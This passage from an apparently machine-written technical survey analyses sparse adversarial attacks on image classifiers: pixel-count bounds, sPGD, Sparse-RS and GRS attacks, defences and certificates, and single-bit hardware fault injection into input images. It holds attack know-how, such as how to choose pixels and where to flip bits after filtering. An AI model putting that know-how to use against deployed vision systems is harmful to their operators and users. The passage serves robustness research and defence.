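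The path can also fall into a "sinkhole", where the steps keep getting shorter and never get past some point. Shamir and colleagues restart the algorithm with new random choices when this happens, and leave open whether sinkholes can always be avoided. They can be unavoidable if the m + 1 inputs are chosen arbitrarily. For example, suppose the output is |a| + |b| + c and the attacker can change only a and b, with c fixed at zero. The output cannot go below zero, although changing c alone would bring it to −1.

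The inverse matrix may not exist either. Shamir and colleagues dismiss this possibility because a random matrix of real numbers has an inverse with probability one, but the matrices in a network are not random in this way. If fewer than m units in some hidden layer are active, the effect of every input passes through fewer than m numbers, and no choice of pixels gives an invertible matrix in that region. So the theorem about hyperplanes is proved, but the claim about deep networks is a heuristic that needs testing.

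### The experiment with eleven pixels

Shamir and colleagues tested it on a network with one hidden layer of 256 ReLUs, which classified 95.72% of MNIST test images correctly. They chose the 11 pixels whose values varied most across the training images and ran the improved algorithm 1,000 times from an image of a 7. They stopped any run that strayed too far from the path or took more than 2,000 steps.

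Many runs failed, but the algorithm eventually found 11 pixels that could be changed in different ways to turn the 7 into each of the other nine digits. It found no solution with only 10 pixels. When the target was a 3, all ten scores matched those of the target image to two decimal places. The score for "3" rose from 2.37 to 18.69, and the score for "7" fell from 11.98 to 4.52.

Ten pixels may also be enough to fool the network, because the algorithm has to reproduce ten scores exactly, whereas a targeted attack only has to make one score higher than the other nine. Like any other search result, eleven is an upper bound on the minimal distance. The published example is a single digit on a small network.

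The number of classes is also a poor guide to the minimal distance on other datasets. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the argument gives 1,001 input values, or at least 334 colour pixels. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of 48 pixels there, although any wrong label counted as success. On CIFAR-10, eleven values could fit into four pixels, and CornerSearch typically needed two, again with any wrong label counting as success.

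### What unlimited pixel values are worth

Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. The number c in the theorem can be as large as necessary, and the network algorithm does not keep the chosen pixels in that range.

In the earlier linear example, an attacker who had to keep every value in the valid range needed to change four of them. Without that limit, changing one value by slightly more than 1,000 steps is enough. In a real network, clipping the pixels to the valid range made the first attack that Modas and colleagues tried fail on most ImageNet pictures.

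Shamir and colleagues suggest changing more pixels by smaller amounts, but don't say how many more. The same limit applies to flipping bits in an 8-bit pixel, but not to flipping exponent bits in a floating-point input.

### Bounds for pixels that stay in range

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) had already proved a result for bounded pixels. They scale every value to between 0 and 1, so an image with n values is a point in an n-dimensional cube of volume 1. Their theorem covers any classifier, not only neural networks, but it guarantees only that an attacker can cause some wrong label, not the one the attacker wants.

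If the classifier assigns a class to at most half of the cube, the points with other labels fill at least half. By a theorem about n-dimensional cubes, if a set has volume V, the points more than k changes away from it have total volume at most exp(−k²/n)/V. Here V is at least one half, so the points in the class that keep their label under any k changes have volume at most 2·exp(−k²/n).

Real images of the class may crowd into this safe part. Let U be the highest probability density of the class anywhere in the cube, which is 1 if its images are spread evenly and larger if they are concentrated. The probability that a random image of the class lies in the safe part is at most U times its volume. The image is therefore either misclassified already or vulnerable to k changes with probability at least

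1 − 2U·exp(−k²/n)

The guarantee is useful only if the budget grows with √n. With U = 1 and the 784 values of an MNIST image, 33 changes give a guarantee of 50%, and 65 give 99%. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a 50% guarantee takes 66 changes. Shamir and colleagues found their MNIST examples at 11 changes, where the formula gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

### The same argument in bits

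*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a similar bound for n-bit strings that are all equally likely. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, an attacker who can flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the error to 50%, and one who can flip about 2.34√n can raise it to 99%. These figures are for long strings; the bounds that hold at every length are about 30% higher.

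The bound comes from the shape of error region that is hardest to reach. This is a ball, meaning all strings within some distance of a central string, because allowing one more flip adds the fewest new strings from which an attacker can reach it. If the centre is the all-zeros string, the error region is the 1% of strings with the fewest ones.

A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits, and the square root of that is about 157. A random string of this length has 12,288 ones on average, with a standard deviation of half the square root, or about 78.4. Suppose the errors are the 1% of strings with the fewest ones. The cutoff for this group is about 2.33 standard deviations, or 183 ones, below the average. Half of all strings are then within about 183 flips of an error, and 99% are within about 366. If the error region has the same size but a different shape, the attacker needs no more flips than this.

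That is 0.7% of the bits for an error rate of 50%, but it is still a lot of hardware faults. A typical two-pixel change found by CornerSearch flips about 24 bits, so trained networks fail at much smaller distances than the bound. The theorem also assumes that the classifier already makes some mistakes, because otherwise there are no misclassified inputs for an attacker to reach.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the √n result to any distribution whose input values are independent, whether or not each is uniform. These results prove only that adversarial examples exist, but *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks of this kind, so finding the examples need not be hard in such cases.

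### Why photographs are different

An image made of uniformly random bits looks like television static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so their top bits usually agree. The background of an MNIST digit is almost entirely black. Photographs and MNIST digits therefore violate both the uniform assumption and the weaker assumption that the values are independent. Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds do not cover distributions that generate images, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for such distributions.

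Shafahi and colleagues' formula accounts for concentrated images through U, but even mild concentration makes it useless. Suppose each pixel of a class stays within one fixed half of its range. The images then lie within 1/2^n of the cube's volume, so U is at least 2^n. For an MNIST-sized image, the formula then guarantees nothing unless the attacker can change more than 653 of the 784 pixels.

Real classes are much more concentrated than that. Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* that about 98 directions in the 3,072-dimensional input space account for 90% of the variation within a typical CIFAR-10 class.

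Shafahi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, so that both kinds of image had almost the same number of values. The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool with ℓ2 attacks, with or without training on adversarial examples. They attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, so the number of dimensions alone does not determine how vulnerable a classifier is.

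None of this proves that classifiers of real images can be robust to sparse changes, but *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) proves that they can be if each class occupies its own region and the regions are far enough apart in ℓ0 distance. The paper also introduces such a classifier, Box-NN, which stores labelled boxes, each with a permitted range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted range, and the image gets the label of the nearest box.

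Changing one pixel, by any amount, changes each of these distances by at most one. If the nearest box is 10 pixels away and the nearest box with a different label is 40 away, an attacker must change at least 15 pixels to alter the label. On MNIST, Pal and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for at least half of the test images against any change to 13 pixels, compared with 12 for the best earlier method.

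Both figures are above eleven, and the guarantee for Box-NN holds even if pixel values are unlimited. So a ten-class MNIST classifier does not have to be vulnerable to changes in about ten pixels. The argument of Shamir and colleagues does not apply to Box-NN because it only checks whether a pixel is in range, so a huge value has no more effect than one that is slightly too large. In a ReLU network, the effect of a pixel can keep growing with its value. Box-NN loses some accuracy when there is no attack or only a weak one, and Pal and colleagues found it hard to train on more complicated images.

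Truncation also limits the effect of extreme values. The classifier discards a few of the largest and smallest contributions from its inputs before adding up the rest. Without truncation, changing a single input can make the sum fail if the change is large enough. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) proves that, for a class of two-label problems with d noisy inputs, truncation cancels the effect of changing far fewer than √d inputs when d is large. If an attacker can change far more than √d inputs, no classifier does better than guessing.

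### Later explanations

Some later work replaced the heuristic steps with proofs, but these concern changes with a small Euclidean length, so they don't establish how many pixels an attacker needs to change. According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), Daniely and Shacham proved that adversarial examples exist in ReLU networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and fewer units in each successive layer. The 2025 paper extends this result to convolutional networks, with no restriction on the number of units.

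Fort and colleagues came closer to testing the idea behind the eleven pixels. They started from a CIFAR-10 training image, allowed it to change only along a limited number of random directions, and searched for an image that the network assigned to another chosen class with at least 50% confidence. Fewer than 72 directions were enough for every class. When each direction was a single input value, making the search a sparse attack on randomly chosen values, it required somewhat more directions, but the increase was small compared with the image's 3,072 values. A few dozen free values can therefore be enough to reach a chosen class in a trained network, though the number is not simply m + 1.

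Shamir later proposed a different explanation with Melamed and BenShmuel in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). They start from the observation that natural images lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They argue that training first pulls the decision boundary close to this surface and then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary to put each training image on the correct side. The boundary is then a short distance from every image, in a direction that leads away from natural images.

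This explains why ordinary adversarial changes look like noise rather than the target class. In experiments on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly at the start of training and then fluctuated, as the model predicts. Attacks restricted to the manifold needed much larger changes, and these did resemble the target class. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) gives a proof for a simple case, in which the manifold is flat and training adjusts only the first of two layers.

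The 2021 model is consistent with sparse attacks, although it uses ℓ2 distance and two classes and doesn't predict how many pixels an attack must change. If the manifold of natural images has k dimensions near some image, a change to one randomly chosen value out of the n input values has on average k/n of its squared length along the manifold. According to the paper, k is 10 to 100 times smaller than n, so on average 90% to 99% of the squared length is perpendicular to the manifold.

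The two explanations imply different effects of adversarial training, which is training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In 2019, Shamir and colleagues expected it not to affect whether sparse adversarial examples exist, because the network stays piecewise linear with the same number of classes. In the 2021 model, adversarial training deepens the dimples and moves the boundary further from the images, so an attacker has to make a larger change.

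## How many pixels today's defended models withstand

Adversarial training makes sparse attacks harder, at least for the attacks that researchers have tried on CIFAR-10. Shamir's earlier and later explanations differ on this point. An attacker who can change 20 pixels fools an ordinary ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on essentially every test image. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, trained a similar network on sparse adversarial examples, and it still classified 61.7% of the images correctly in the same test. That figure is only an upper bound, and other attacks lower it considerably.

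### Three attacks in one test

Zhong and Liu built the test, sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), from three attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all three fail. Two are versions of sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), a white-box attack. The third is Sparse-RS, a black-box random search that uses only the network's scores.

sPGD splits the change to an image into two parts: a colour change for every pixel, and a mask that switches on at most k of them. A mask of ones and zeros has no useful gradient, so the attack gives each pixel a continuous score and switches on the k pixels with the highest scores. At each step it uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the colours and the scores. If the attack is still failing and the mask has not changed for three steps in a row, it draws new scores at random.

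The projected version adjusts only the colours of pixels currently in the mask. The unprojected version adjusts the colours of all pixels, so a pixel that joins the mask later has already had its colour adjusted along the gradient. Zhong and Liu found that the two complement each other, since the projected version is better at refining a set of pixels and the unprojected version is better at finding new sets.

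Sparse-RS starts by setting k random pixels to random extreme colours. At each step it swaps some of them for other random pixels and keeps the new set only if it brings the image closer to a wrong label. It swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* explains why the test needs both kinds of attack. sPGD keeps every step it takes, even if the step didn't help, so it depends on the gradient being right. The gradient is often wrong in networks trained against sPGD, a problem known as gradient masking. On Zhong and Liu's best network, the stronger version of sPGD left 80.5% robust accuracy, while Sparse-RS left 61.4%. However, Sparse-RS ignores the gradient even when it would help. When the attacker could change 50 pixels of an ImageNet picture, Sparse-RS left 40.3% robust accuracy on the XCiT network, compared with 30.5% for sPGD.

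In a simple model from the paper, an attack succeeds much faster if it keeps only the steps that help. The attacker can change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Only 50 of the 1,024 are useful, and at least ten of the changed pixels must be among them. The gradient contains no information about which pixels are useful. An attack that keeps every step finds a working set at most once in about 70 million steps. One that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average, because it accumulates useful pixels.

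### What the gradient predicts about a whole pixel

The paper's own attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), is meant to replace all three. Like Sparse-RS, it maintains a set of k pixels with a colour for each, proposes swaps, and keeps those that work. But GRS uses the gradient to choose the swaps.

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, whereas a sparse attack may move a pixel across its entire range. Scale the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to one pixel's C channels. If the attacker changes the pixel by v, the gradient predicts that the margin will change by g·v. Let λ be a limit on how quickly the gradient itself can change as the pixel's colour changes. Then

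|true change − g·v| ≤ λ‖v‖²/2 ≤ λC/2

When the pixel has moved a fraction t of the way from its old colour to its new one, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most λt‖v‖. Adding up these differences along the path gives the first bound, and the second holds because no channel can change by more than 1.

For example, the gradient might predict that changing a colour pixel (C = 3) will lower the margin by 0.3. If λ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.15, so the margin must fall. If λ is 0.4, the error can reach 0.6, so the margin might rise by as much as 0.3. Changing the same pixel by 1/255 as much would divide the predicted drop by 255 but the error bound by 65,025, which is why gradients are much more reliable for small changes.

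The bound cannot say in advance where the gradient is reliable, because the paper does not estimate λ, and ReLU networks are smooth only in pieces. The researchers therefore measured reliability directly. They paused a search partway through on 17 networks and compared the gradient's predictions with the true effect of adding or removing each pixel. The measurements led to five rules:

1. Accept a swap only if it improves the true loss. The correlation between the predicted and true effects of adding a pixel was just 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and it was negative on the two trained against sPGD.
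2. Follow the gradient's ranking loosely when choosing pixels to add. GRS draws a pixel with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its predicted benefit exceeds the average. With T = 4, a pixel four standard deviations above average is 2.7 times as likely as an average one. With T = 1 it would be 55 times as likely. On two robust ImageNet networks, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08, but on average they raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.
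3. Follow the ranking more closely, with T = 1, when choosing pixels to remove. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the predicted ranking of these pixels had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.65 with the true one, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for pixels to add.
4. Set each channel of a new pixel to its minimum or maximum, whichever the sign of the gradient favours, and leave it there. This was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases on the nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, where chance would give 12.5%.
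5. Don't propose the same pixel again until a swap succeeds. The gradient stays the same until then, so the search would otherwise keep returning to the same few pixels.

The first rule matters most by far. When GRS ignored it and accepted every swap, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points. Dropping the fifth rule raised robust accuracy by 4.0 points on one of the networks trained against sPGD and barely changed it on the other CIFAR-10 networks tested.

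### GRS against the ensemble

The main comparison has 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the researchers tested one ordinary network at budgets of 5 and 10 pixels, and 11 defended networks at 20. Nine of the defended networks come from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and were trained against dense attacks. The other two are Zhong and Liu's sAT and sTRADES, named after their training methods. On ImageNet, the researchers tested one ordinary and four robust networks at 20, 50 and 100 pixels, with 50 as the main setting. Each attack had 10,000 steps per image, and none of the images had been used to tune GRS.

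These are some of the robust accuracies, where a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Network | Budget in pixels | Better sPGD version | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 20 | 10.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
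| CIFAR-10, sAT | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS was significantly stronger than the whole sAA ensemble in eight settings and significantly weaker in one, the ResNet-18 trained against ℓ2 attacks. In the other nine, the difference was not significant. GRS was also weaker on the ordinary ImageNet network at 100 pixels, where accuracy was 0.9% under GRS and 0.3% under sAA. GRS needs gradients, so it can't replace Sparse-RS for an attacker who can only query the model.

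GRS needs less computation than the sAA ensemble, though. If a backward pass through the network counts as two forward passes, each step of GRS takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and each step of the ensemble takes up to seven. GRS took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 527 to 699 for the three members of sAA. Those sAA times come from running all three members on every image. sAA normally skips images that an earlier member has already broken, so in practice GRS saves less time on weak networks.

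The gradient did not appear useful on sTRADES in any of the single-swap measurements, yet GRS beat Sparse-RS on that network by 3.4 points. The paper does not explain why. More computation also helps. Running a simpler variant of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered the figure from 58.0% to 55.3%.

*σ-zero* (2024) describes a minimal-norm attack of the same name. The ℓ0 count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes, so it has no useful gradient. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth function,

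Σ vᵢ² / (vᵢ² + σ)

where vᵢ is the change to value i and σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, for example, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, close to a full change, while a change of 0.01 counts as only 0.09. The attack lowers the loss until the image fools the network, then lowers the count, and switches back whenever the label becomes correct again.

When attacks could change up to 20 pixels, the nine RobustBench networks kept 19% to 37% robust accuracy against σ-zero and 3% to 12% against GRS. σ-zero minimises the number of changed values rather than changed pixels, which puts it at a slight disadvantage in this comparison. On two of the five ImageNet networks, the two attacks were about equally strong.

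### Training on sparse attacks

In sAT, every training step runs 20 iterations of sPGD on the images and then trains the network to label the altered images correctly. sTRADES also trains on the original images, and penalizes the network if the attack changes its predictions. Both let the attack change more pixels in training than in testing (120 compared with 20 on CIFAR-10).

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, improved sTRADES by adding random noise to the training images and by using soft labels, which spread some probability over several classes. They also developed a fast version that takes only one attack step per image. This is how the methods compare on CIFAR-10:

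| Training | Accuracy with no attack | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels (sAA) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | not given |
| sAT | 84.5% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| sTRADES | 89.8% | 61.7% | 5 h 30 min |
| sTRADES with noise and soft labels | 82.2% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| Fast version | 82.5% | 63.0% | 50 min |

The most robust network is 3.8 points more accurate under attack than plain sTRADES but 7.6 points less accurate on clean images. Its 65.5% accuracy under attack was measured with sAA, so GRS would probably lower it by a few points, as it did for sTRADES.

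One-step training can fail badly without these additions. A network that Zhong and colleagues trained with one-step sPGD classified 90.4% of images correctly under the one-step attack but none under sAA. They attribute the failure to the single step picking poor pixel locations, so that the network learns to resist changes only there.

Training against other kinds of attack helps much less. In Zhong and Liu's tests at 20 pixels, networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks kept a robust accuracy of 5% to 14%, and those trained against ℓ1 attacks about 17%.

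### Pixels in clusters

Even GRS substantially overestimates the robust accuracy of sTRADES. Zhong and Liu also adapted sAA to confine its changes to small square patches, which they treat as a separate kind of attack. With two patches of 3 by 3 pixels, it cut the network's robust accuracy to 46.7%. Two such patches contain 18 pixels, so these adversarial examples are also within the ordinary budget of 20. The robust accuracy of sTRADES at 20 pixels is therefore at most 46.7%, almost 9 points below the 55.3% from the longer GRS search.

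The difference is even larger on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. A network trained with sAT had a robust accuracy of 61.2% when the attacker could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when those pixels had to form two 10-by-10 patches. An attacker who can change any 200 pixels can also choose the ones in those patches, so the search for scattered pixels evidently missed most of the adversarial examples. The 10.0% figure is therefore the better estimate of robustness to 200 changed pixels.

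Training a model on patch attacks makes it more robust to them. On CIFAR-10, this training raised robust accuracy against two 3-by-3 patches from 46.7% to 72.3% and lowered accuracy without an attack from 89.8% to 87.9%.

### Filtering out isolated pixels

A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small window around it. If eight pixels in a 3-by-3 window have values near 100 and an attacker sets the ninth to 255, the median stays near 100, so the filter removes almost all of the change. Photographers use these filters to remove random black and white specks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an entry that applied one to images before passing them to several adversarially trained networks.

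In *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024), median filtering restored the original prediction for 98% of the images altered by a pixel attack, but for only 35.7% across all the attacks tested. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) tried single-pixel attacks on online services that detect forbidden images. The filter reduced the attacks' success rate to below 5% for pornographic images and halved it for violent and political ones, but it also made the services somewhat less accurate.

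None of these attackers planned for the filter. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), the attacker treats the filter as part of the network and searches for images that fool the two together. With a 2-by-2 filter on CIFAR-10, this succeeded on every image tried. The attack could change any number of pixels, so the result doesn't show how many a sparse attack would need, but the number may not be large. In a smooth part of an image, an attacker must change five of the nine pixels in a 3-by-3 window to control its median. If the attacker fills a 3-by-3 patch with one extreme colour, the filter restores the four corners and leaves a cross of five altered pixels. The patches that already work well against sTRADES would therefore partly survive the filter.

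Another option is to detect altered images and reject them. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical test that detected sPGD attacks almost perfectly at budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. The test was not tried on the one- and two-pixel changes that can fool many undefended networks.

### Guarantees

A certificate proves that no change within a given budget can alter the label, so it gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

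Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, obtain one by hiding most of the image. Their classifier keeps s randomly chosen pixels, replaces the rest with a symbol that means "missing", and asks a network for a label. It repeats this with many random choices and outputs the label with the most votes. An attacker who changes k of the image's d pixels can influence a vote only if at least one changed pixel is among the s that were kept. The probability of this is

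Δ = 1 − C(d − k, s) / C(d, s)

so no label's share of the votes can rise or fall by more than Δ. If the correct label has a share above 0.5 + Δ, it keeps its majority whatever the attacker does.

For an MNIST image, d is 784. With s = 45 and k = 8, the probability that all eight changed pixels stay hidden is

(739/784) × (738/783) × … × (732/777) ≈ 0.622

which makes Δ about 0.378. The guarantee therefore holds for any image whose correct label gets more than 87.8% of the votes. At this setting even a unanimous vote guarantees no more than 11 pixels, since with 12 the attacker could influence over half of the votes. Keeping fewer pixels reduces Δ but gives the network less to work with: with s = 5, accuracy on MNIST was only about 32%, compared with 97% at s = 45.

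For more than half of the MNIST test images, Levine and Feizi guaranteed that no change to eight pixels would alter their classifier's label. On ImageNet, the median guarantee was 16 pixels. The classifier estimates vote shares from a random sample, so these guarantees hold with high probability, not certainty. Box-NN has since reached 13 pixels on MNIST with guarantees that don't depend on random sampling.

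Photographs are harder to defend. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) applied the same method to CIFAR-10 with a budget of 25 pixels. When the classifier kept 25 of an image's 1,024 pixels, it classified 68.28% of unattacked images correctly, and the guarantee covered 13.28% of images. When the classifier kept 50 pixels, the guarantee covered no images, because 25 changed pixels could then influence about 72% of the votes.

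### Checking ordinary networks

Exact verification leaves the network as it is and tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, too many to check one by one. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) checks them in large groups. For each group, the program constructs a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the network's margin. The worst change to a linear function is easy to find, as in the example with four greyscale pixels. If the function stays positive under that change, the group is safe. If not, the program splits the group and tries again with tighter bounds, and it gives the smallest remaining groups to an exact solver.

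This approach has improved quickly. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) reports speedups of 1.24 to 7.07 times over an earlier verifier, CoVerD, on its hardest problems. Deng and colleagues took 740 cases from small MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks in which σ-zero had found no adversarial example with five or fewer changed pixels. They proved robustness in 641, while CoVerD did so in 100 and an improved version of CoVerD in 375.

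When an attack and a verifier are run on the same network, the true robust accuracy lies between their results. For one small convolutional network, tested on 100 MNIST digits, the two agree at five pixels. The σ-zero attack failed to break 67 images, and Deng and colleagues proved all 67 robust. At six pixels, the attack left 62 unbroken and the verifier proved 55 robust, so the true robust accuracy on these images is between 55% and 62%. The gap can grow quickly as more pixels are changed. On a network for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the attack left 47 of 100 images unbroken at six pixels, and the verifier proved only four robust.

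For CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested only ten images at a budget of three pixels. Known attacks failed on five of them, and the verifier proved four of those five robust. There is no comparable guarantee for sTRADES at 20 pixels, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 46.7%. For the classifier that keeps 25 pixels, true robust accuracy at a budget of 25 pixels is between 13.28% and 68.28%.

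### When the change comes after the filter

A hardware fault can change the image after some of these defences have processed it. If a device filters each frame and then stores the result in SRAM, a fault in that memory alters pixels that have already been filtered. A detector has the same weakness unless it examines the copy that the network reads. Authenticating camera data and using error-correcting memory protect other parts of the image's path to the network.

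Adversarial training still helps because it changes the network's weights, which affect how it handles any input. Certificates also remain valid as long as the change meets their assumptions. Flipping k bits of a stored image can alter at most k pixels, so a guarantee against any five-pixel change also covers any five bit-flips. The reverse doesn't hold, because changing one pixel can take several flips. If moving a pixel to an extreme colour takes about 12 flips, as estimated earlier, a 20-pixel attack takes about 240.

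Some devices convert pixels to floating-point numbers before the first layer, and a fault in an exponent bit can then produce a value outside the normal pixel range. Deng and colleagues' proofs assume that every pixel stays within that range, and adversarial training uses only images that do, so neither offers any assurance against such a fault. Randomised ablation does, because a hidden pixel cannot affect a vote, however extreme its value. It works only if the fault hits the image before the classifier chooses which pixels to keep, and if the device has time to run the network on many random selections of pixels for every frame.

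## One flipped bit in a CIFAR-10 image, and the case for faulting the input

Dumont and colleagues reduced the sparse attack to a single flipped bit, the smallest possible change to a digital image. They simulated it on a ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 images. They first found sensitive pixels in an image with a sparse attack, either the one-pixel attack or CornerSearch. They then tried every fault their fault model allowed in those pixels and ran the network on each altered image.

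For a picture of a horse, the one-pixel attack selected ten pixels, and 19 single-bit flips in them changed the network's answer. The paper doesn't give the number of flips tried, but ten colour pixels hold 10 × 3 × 8 = 240 bits, so about 8% of the possible flips worked. One flip also changed the answer from deer to cat in a second picture and from truck to ship in a third.

The paper also doesn't list which bits worked. Top bits are the most likely, since flipping them changes a value the most, but the ten pixels have 30 top bits and only 19 flips worked. At least 11 of the top-bit flips must therefore have failed, even in pixels chosen for their sensitivity. The paper doesn't separate flips from 0 to 1 from flips from 1 to 0 either, so it is unclear how many of the 19 an attacker who can only set bits could use.

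Selecting pixels first saves little work if one flip is enough. The one-pixel attack took Su and colleagues an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations per image, and testing all 24,576 single flips takes slightly more and misses none. Selection is much more useful for pairs of flips, because 240 bits form 28,680 pairs, compared with 302 million in the whole image.

### Three images and no success rate

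The simulation proves that one flip can be enough, but the paper gives no success rate. It shows three images and doesn't explain how the researchers chose them.

A single flip changes only one pixel, so it can fool the network only on images where some one-pixel change would. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack succeeded on about 30% of CIFAR-10 images, though on other networks, and it may have missed some vulnerable images. A flip is also a much more limited change. It can turn a pixel into only 24 of the 16.8 million possible colours. The attack's successful changes moved each of the three channels by 123 to 145 steps on average, whereas a flip moves only one channel, by at most 128. The success rate for single flips on similar networks is therefore probably well below 30%.

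Dumont and colleagues promised a detailed evaluation of this "One-Bit-Attack" in later publications, but it doesn't seem to have appeared. It isn't in dblp's *Mathieu Dumont*, a publication list last updated in March 2024. The group turned to other targets. Dumont, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in the conference slides *Laser Fault Injection against Embedded Neural Network Model*, list faults in weights, instructions and activation functions among their current and planned work, but not faults in inputs. Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) attacked weights in *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, and Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a processor skips an instruction in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks*. Dumont's 2020 doctoral thesis is on another subject, electromagnetic faults in secure circuits,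 according to Grafiati's *Tesi sul tema "Attaque par injection de faute"*, a bibliography of theses.

The missing experiment, testing every single-bit flip in all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, would take about 246 million evaluations, or about seven hours at 10,000 images per second.

### The argument for the input

Dumont and colleagues consider an attacker who has physical access to a device and wants its network to give a wrong answer. They ask where in the computation a fault would be most useful, and argue as follows:

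1. Many devices take their input directly from a sensor, so the attacker can't submit an altered file, as most research on adversarial examples assumes.
2. A fault in the last layers would affect the answer most directly, but the time the network takes to get there varies, which makes it hard to inject the fault at the right moment.
3. The hidden layers tolerate many faults, so an attacker would need a large number of them.
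4. A well-trained network should also ignore random changes to its input, but sparse adversarial examples show that a few carefully chosen bits can fool it.

They conclude that the input layer is "of high interest for an adversary", but they did not test this on hardware. Their laser experiment set bits in a microcontroller's flash memory, which usually holds the weights, while the image is in SRAM. For SRAM, they rely on earlier laser experiments, including those of Roscian and colleagues.

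### Devices with no file to edit

Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, agree that attackers can rarely edit the input of a deployed system, and add that most attacks don't account for the processing between the sensor and the network. In their tests, a simple averaging filter in front of the network greatly weakened all four attacks they tried, including JSMA, which changes only a few pixels, but too much averaging made the network less accurate.

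If a device replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 window, a flip of 128 steps becomes a change of about 14 steps in each of nine pixels. Shrinking the image weakens the flip even more. Suppose a camera takes pictures of 640 by 480 pixels and the device reduces them to 32 by 32 by averaging. Each pixel that the network receives is then the average of 300 camera pixels, so a top-bit flip in one of them changes the average by 128/300, or 0.43 of a step, which is at most one step after rounding. Some devices instead keep one pixel in 300 and discard the rest, so most flips have no effect.

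A one-bit attack therefore has to flip a bit in the final copy of the image, after any filtering and resizing. If the fault occurs earlier, the attacker needs more flips and has to account for the processing when choosing them.

An attacker with this much access may also have easier options. Somebody who can open a device and point a laser at its chip can often hold a printed picture in front of its camera or put a sticker on the object in view. The advantage of a fault is that bystanders see nothing unusual, and Dumont and colleagues add that a single faulty bit could be very hard to detect. This matters most when people are watching the scene or the device stores its pictures for later inspection. If it stores the faulty copy, one wrong pixel value looks like ordinary noise.

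### Hitting the right moment

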